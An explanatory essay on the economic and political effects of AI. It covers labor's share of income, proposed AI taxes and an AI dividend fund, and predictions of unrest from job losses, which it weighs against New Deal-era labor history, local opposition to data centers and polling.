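Even if AI makes pay more equal, Shah could still be right about labor's share. Suppose a lawyer earns $200,000 and her paralegal earns $60,000. AI lets the paralegal handle simple cases, so the lawyer's pay falls to $140,000 and the paralegal's rises to $80,000. The lawyer now earns less than twice as much as the paralegal, down from more than three times as much. But together they earn $40,000 less, and that money goes to the firm's owners unless clients get it through lower fees.

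### Corporate taxes and an AI dividend

Shah proposes a set of policies he calls the American Prosperity Compact. He told Kofinas that such measures would become politically necessary as labor's share declined. *The Compact Is the Cage*, an essay by a novelist who agrees with Shah about the problem but rejects his solution, lists the main parts. Corporations would pay a "value-added" tax and a "displacement tax" that would rise as they replaced workers with AI. An American AI Dividend Fund would send money to every citizen. Shah would also loosen licensing rules and build more energy supply, which is the part of the plan the novelist likes.

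The critic objects that companies will move abroad to avoid the taxes, and notes that Shah himself wants more international coordination to prevent this. The risk depends on what the government taxes, since a company can move its profits more easily than its customers. The critic also argues that small firms would suffer most because they can't afford tax departments.

The displacement tax would also be hard to apply. In the data so far, employers have mostly hired fewer people, and a tax office can't easily tell which jobs a company would have created without AI.

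The model for the dividend is the Alaska Permanent Fund, which invests part of the state's oil revenue and pays residents a yearly sum. According to a bill from Sanders's Senate office, the payment was $3,284 in 2022 and $1,000 in 2025. A $1,000 payment would replace less than 1.5% of an analyst's lost $70,000 salary.

A national fund would need to be enormous to pay even that. Private investors valued OpenAI at more than $850 billion in June 2026, according to Fortune's *Should Americans get an equity stake in AI* (2026). If the public owned the whole company and the fund paid out 4% of its value each year, each of some 340 million Americans would get about $100 a year from a total of $34 billion. A dividend could give people a stake in AI's success, but it wouldn't replace wages unless the fund owned far more than one company.

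Money may not be enough. In Mounk's interview *David Autor on the Scars That Money Can’t Heal*, he and Autor discuss why a check can't compensate workers for lost dignity. Shah seems to share some of this worry. His critic quotes him admitting that he fears losing his own sense of purpose, although he has no serious money worries.

### Will both parties move left?

Shah ended his conversation with Kofinas by predicting that both major US parties would move well to the left on economic redistribution while staying about as far apart on cultural questions as they are now.

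He got some support within weeks. Bernie Sanders, the left-wing senator, proposed taxing AI companies to create a public wealth fund. President Trump said he would meet AI companies to discuss government stakes in them, so that "the American public essentially becomes a partner", according to CPA Practice Advisor's *Sovereign Wealth Fund Tax on AI Companies Unveiled by Sanders*. Dario Amodei of Anthropic wrote that fast growth should create a tax base for "shared prosperity". But according to Fortune, the proposals left open who would run a fund, whether it would vote its shares and how the money would reach households.

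Trump's interest is weaker evidence for the forecast than it looks. A company that donates a few shares to the public before listing on the stock market gives up relatively little and gains political goodwill. A Republican can welcome that without supporting higher taxes or larger benefits. Democrats won a large victory in the November midterm elections, which Kofinas and Deluard discussed as part of a worldwide turn toward economic populism. The result may show that voters are moving in the direction Shah expects, but it doesn't show that Republicans are.

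### Kofinas challenges the good news about the young

Kofinas pushed back about inequality in one of these conversations, which wasn't about AI. In October he and Grant Williams interviewed Philipp Carlsson-Szlezak, who co-wrote "The Kids Are Alright", a paper on young people and money. Carlsson-Szlezak argues that Millennials and Gen Z have higher incomes and more wealth than earlier generations did at the same age. He says they are buying homes later, but still buying them. He blames their pessimism on inflated expectations, poor comparisons and social media.

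According to the notes that Kofinas published with the episode, he and Williams questioned the idea of a K-shaped economy. They also challenged the paper on family formation, the cost of raising children and the middle of the income distribution. The notes give neither their exact objections nor the replies, but each is a place where a good average could mislead:

- A couple with $90,000 and no children has $45,000 per person, and a couple with the same income and two children has $22,500. If young people put off having children because they can't afford them, the delay makes them look richer.
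- An ordinary price index reflects what the average household buys. If child care costs rise faster than other prices, parents' incomes won't go as far as the adjusted figures suggest.
- Suppose five people earn $30,000, $40,000, $50,000, $60,000 and $120,000. If the last one's income rises to $220,000, the average goes from $60,000 to $80,000, but the person in the middle still earns $50,000.

These objections could all be right even if AI has played no part in what they describe. Carlsson-Szlezak's figures cover what people have already earned and saved, so even if they hold up, they don't show how the next graduates will do. Will Manidis, another of Kofinas's guests, talks about AI specifically, saying that the wealth it creates is concentrating in a few people and zip codes.

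"Financial nihilism", Kofinas's best-known idea about money, means speculating on assets that one considers worthless. When he defined it on *Top Traders Unplugged*, he didn't apply it to AI shares or to workers who fear for their jobs. It also doesn't fit most of the AI boom very well, because someone who buys shares in a chipmaker because she expects it to earn huge profits thinks the company is worth something, even if she pays far too much.

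## Could job losses and concentrated wealth lead to unrest?

Will Manidis expects the people who lose out from AI to turn violent before they get a better deal. He argued this in the paid second hour of his conversation with Kofinas, released in May 2026. According to Hidden Forces' *God, AI, and the Coming Violence*, he thinks AI wealth is collecting so quickly in a few hands and places that most people won't share in it, whereas many did share in the wealth from earlier technologies. He believes a new social contract will follow, with new terms for what workers, owners and the government owe one another, but he predicts attacks on people and infrastructure along the way.

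In the free first hour, Manidis argued that the institutions Western countries built in the twentieth century can no longer provide order or meaning. His forecast depends on this as much as on AI, because people who trust elections and courts have other ways to press their demands. The episode notes don't show whether Kofinas agreed.

The Oxford economist Carvalho considers a related danger much less likely. *The Political-Economic Risks of AI* (Carvalho, 2025) explores a future in which human-level AI radically concentrates the world economy and breaks democratic institutions. He calls this a "tail risk", an improbable outcome that would do great harm.

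Sharing in the wealth from AI has become slightly easier since the spring. In May, on the Bankless podcast episode *AI Populism* (2026), the journalist Jasmine Sun pointed out that most people couldn't own any part of the leading AI companies because they were private. Anthropic has since sold shares to the public, and in his November 25 episode Kofinas discussed the market volatility that followed. The share sale helps people who have savings to invest, but not someone who has just lost her salary.

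### Did violence bring about the New Deal?

Manidis's main evidence is historical. In April, OpenAI published a policy paper that cited the New Deal, Franklin Roosevelt's 1930s reforms, as a model for adapting to AI. Goldman (2026) reported in *Sam Altman says AI superintelligence is so big that we need a* that critics called OpenAI's ideas a cover for "regulatory nihilism". In *No "New Deal" for OpenAI*, Manidis objected that employers had accepted the New Deal only after decades of bloodshed. He says he has no sympathy for terror, but he complains that OpenAI wants the settlement without the pressure that produced it. He notes that its thirteen-page paper uses the word "union" once.

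He is right that the period was violent. In *American Labor Violence* (1969), a history written for a US government commission, Philip Taft and Philip Ross judged that no other industrial country had such a bloody record. But they also found that violence nearly always hurt the unions involved and rarely won strikers anything.

The dates of Manidis's examples fit his argument less well. The biggest battle on his list was at Blair Mountain, West Virginia, in 1921, where about 10,000 armed miners fought for five days. The miners lost, and US union membership fell from about five million in 1920 to about three million in 1933. In his last example, police killed ten people during a steel strike in Chicago in 1937, two years after Congress passed the Social Security Act and the Wagner Act, which protects the right to unionize.

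Manidis leaves out 1934, which would strengthen his case. Strikes in San Francisco, Minneapolis and Toledo turned deadly that year, and Congress acted within months. Fear of disorder probably helped, but so did a depression that had put about a quarter of the workforce out of a job and elections that gave Roosevelt's party huge majorities.

Most of the dead on Manidis's list were also workers. At Lattimer, Pennsylvania, in 1897, a sheriff's posse shot nineteen unarmed miners. At Ludlow, Colorado, in 1914, the National Guard attacked a strikers' camp, and eleven children died. In these cases the authorities attacked people for organizing, which is weak evidence for Manidis's prediction that people with a grievance will attack data centers and individuals.

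Striking steelworkers also had bargaining power because a mill earned nothing while they stayed out. Office workers replaced by software would lack that power, since they would have no work to withhold. This makes a peaceful bargain harder to reach, but it also removes the picket line, where many of the old clashes began.

On the other hand, today's workers already have much of what the earlier ones fought for, including Social Security, unemployment insurance and a legal right to unionize. Far more of them can also vote than in 1892, when most women and, in practice, most Black southerners could not. But these protections are weakest for the people AI seems to be harming most so far. Unemployment insurance pays people who have lost a job, so a graduate who can't find a first job usually gets nothing. Federal law also doesn't protect union organizing by managers and supervisors, which leaves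 out many white-collar workers.

### Taylor's forecast and Kofinas's reply

In the next episode, recorded on May 12, Kofinas interviewed Miles Taylor, a former chief of staff at the US Department of Homeland Security who later worked on security strategy at Google. According to Hidden Forces' *AI and the Collapse of State Power*, Taylor expects people whom AI displaces or leaves behind to cause waves of domestic unrest, including some attacks on technological infrastructure. He considers this a more immediate threat than war between great powers.

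Taylor gave another reason in the free hour, and it doesn't depend on jobs. He said technology is giving individuals powers that only governments used to have, and making it easier for them to organize against the state. About 500 people worked on Russia's online meddling in the 2016 US election, he said, and he could now run a very similar operation alone. His argument is mostly about people's ability to attack, whereas Manidis explains why they might want to. Taylor's ranking of threats assumes that the United States and China avoid a conflict that could turn nuclear.

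According to a machine-made transcript of Hidden Forces' *AI and the Collapse of State Power* (2026), Kofinas said he "couldn't agree more" when Taylor said society urgently needed to discuss how democracy could survive such powerful individuals. He gave his own work as an example, saying Anthropic's Claude was a better senior producer than anyone he had ever tried to hire. He had no producers on staff, so AI didn't replace one, but it may have removed his reason to hire one. US payroll records show the same pattern on a larger scale.

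Kofinas also had doubts about how far history could guide them. The Industrial Revolution strained relations between labor and capital, he said, and governments created new regulators to mediate. In every earlier case he knew of, the state came out stronger. This time he thought the opposite might happen, and that AI could undermine the government's power to mediate along with the social contract itself. (He added that he wished he understood the earlier revolutions better.)

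If he is right, Manidis's parallel has a serious problem. Roosevelt's government was strong enough to impose terms on unwilling employers. A much weaker state might face the violence but be unable to deliver the settlement.

Taylor wants power to pass from Washington to states, towns and networks of citizens. Kofinas questioned this remedy too, pointing out that the first US constitution, the Articles of Confederation, failed partly because the central government couldn't tax or enforce laws. He also asked whether small groups were really a greater long-term danger than China.

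The two men nevertheless ended on what Kofinas, in his introduction, called "guarded optimism", because humanity had survived the nuclear age. Taylor's own argument weakens that reassurance. Few countries could build nuclear weapons, and the main ones signed treaties to limit them. AI is spreading much more widely, and Taylor said he would bet everything he had that the United States and China won't reach an arms-control deal on it with any lasting effect.

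### Job losses in outsourcing economies

Manidis and Kofinas also discussed AI-driven job losses in Southeast Asia and other economies that have grown by doing service work for foreign companies. Call centers are an obvious place for these losses to begin, because chatbots can already answer many of the questions customers call about.

Even so, the outsourcing economies might not lose jobs first. If a bank closes a call center of 1,000 people in Ohio, automates half the work and moves the other half to Manila, 500 jobs disappear worldwide but the Philippines gains 500. Manila could lose those jobs later if software becomes cheaper than its workers too.

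The New Deal is also a poor guide to what would happen there. It settled a conflict inside one country, whose government could tax and regulate the employers. Call center workers in Manila can't vote on how the United States taxes AI companies, and the dividend that Alap Shah proposes would go to American citizens. The Philippine government would have to pay for any support out of an economy that had just lost some export income.

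### Hostility to AI is common, and violence is rare

Robert Armstrong's account was milder than Manidis's or Taylor's. In their November episode, he and Kofinas discussed the local politics that make data centers harder to build and the anxiety spreading among white-collar workers. According to Hidden Forces, Armstrong thinks industry leaders who refuse to take responsibility for the misuse of AI may regret it. The "unrest in France" in the episode's title was about public finances, not AI. A month earlier, Kofinas and the journalist Rana Foroohar ended a conversation about the Arctic by discussing the populist backlash against AI and corporate concentration, and what might rebuild a sense of shared sacrifice. The notes to these two episodes don't include Kofinas's own view of the backlash.

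The opposition to data centers is genuine, according to Ben Green of the University of Michigan, who told *Fortune* that anyone who doubts it should attend a town hall or city council meeting (Ford School, *Green*, 2026). *AI Data Centers and the Concentration of Wealth* (Schneier and Nathan Sanders, 2026) points out that it also crosses party lines. Manidis counted 188 groups in about two dozen states coordinating their legal strategies, and $162 billion in projects that opponents had blocked or delayed.

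He presents these figures as a warning, but they also show ordinary politics working, and people who can stop a project at a public meeting have less reason to attack it. The city council of New Brunswick, New Jersey, voted unanimously against a data center. Maine's legislature passed a statewide moratorium, though the governor vetoed it.

Sun argued that most people have no say over how companies train AI models or what those models do, so they protest against the data centers in their towns. Schneier and Sanders worry that this focus on data centers distracts people from a bigger problem, the power of the AI companies.

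Polls suggest that AI worries voters but isn't yet one of their main concerns. Sun cited February 2026 polling by Blue Rose Research in which AI ranked 29th of 39 issues, although it had risen faster than any other issue over the previous year. AI may influence voters more than its ranking suggests, because the cost of living and the economy were at the top, and voters who blame AI for either may choose that issue instead.

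There have been rare acts of violence against the industry and its supporters. In April, someone fired 13 shots at the home of an Indianapolis city councilman and left a note that read "NO DATA CENTERS". By mid-May, attackers had also struck the home of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, twice, once with a Molotov cocktail and once with gunfire. According to Bankless, the man who threw the Molotov cocktail had written about his fear that AI would kill everyone. Neither he nor the Indianapolis gunman appears to have acted over a lost job, the motive Manidis and Taylor have in mind.

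Sun thinks recent political attackers in the United States have had different motives and don't belong to one movement, but that many are young, spend much of their time in extreme online communities and have stopped believing that democracy gives them a voice. She also cited surveys in which 10% to 20% of Americans say that assassinating a bad public figure can be justified. Such figures are probably too high. Westwood, Grimmer and colleagues found in *Current research overstates American support for political violence* (2022) that careless answers and vague questions inflate them.

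Mass unrest also differs from an isolated attack because it needs many people with the same grievance, not just one person. US unemployment is still low, so there isn't yet a large group of workers whom AI has displaced. If Taylor is right that individuals are becoming more dangerous, isolated attacks could do more damage even if the public grows no angrier.

### How much time is there to adapt?

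Governments may have time to act before things get that bad. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that even if AI's abilities improve fast, its economic effects will arrive only as fast as people and organizations can change, which they expect to take decades. They want governments to concentrate on making society better able to absorb shocks and recover from them.

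They expect institutions to keep shaping how people use new technology, as institutions have in the past. Manidis, whom they weren't answering, treats today's institutions as exhausted. Two of Kofinas's guests doubt that governments will act in time. Paul Kedrosky expects meaningful regulation only after a major failure, and Taylor thinks too few people will wake up before a tragedy.

A slow transition wouldn't guarantee a peaceful one either. The Wagner Act came forty-three years after the first clash on Manidis's list, and most of the violence he describes happened in between. More time helps only if governments use it, for example to prepare support for displaced workers before they need it. OpenAI's paper proposed a safety net that would expand automatically once job displacement passed a set level. Manidis called the idea "genuinely interesting" but complained that OpenAI hadn't said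 what the level should be or who would pay.
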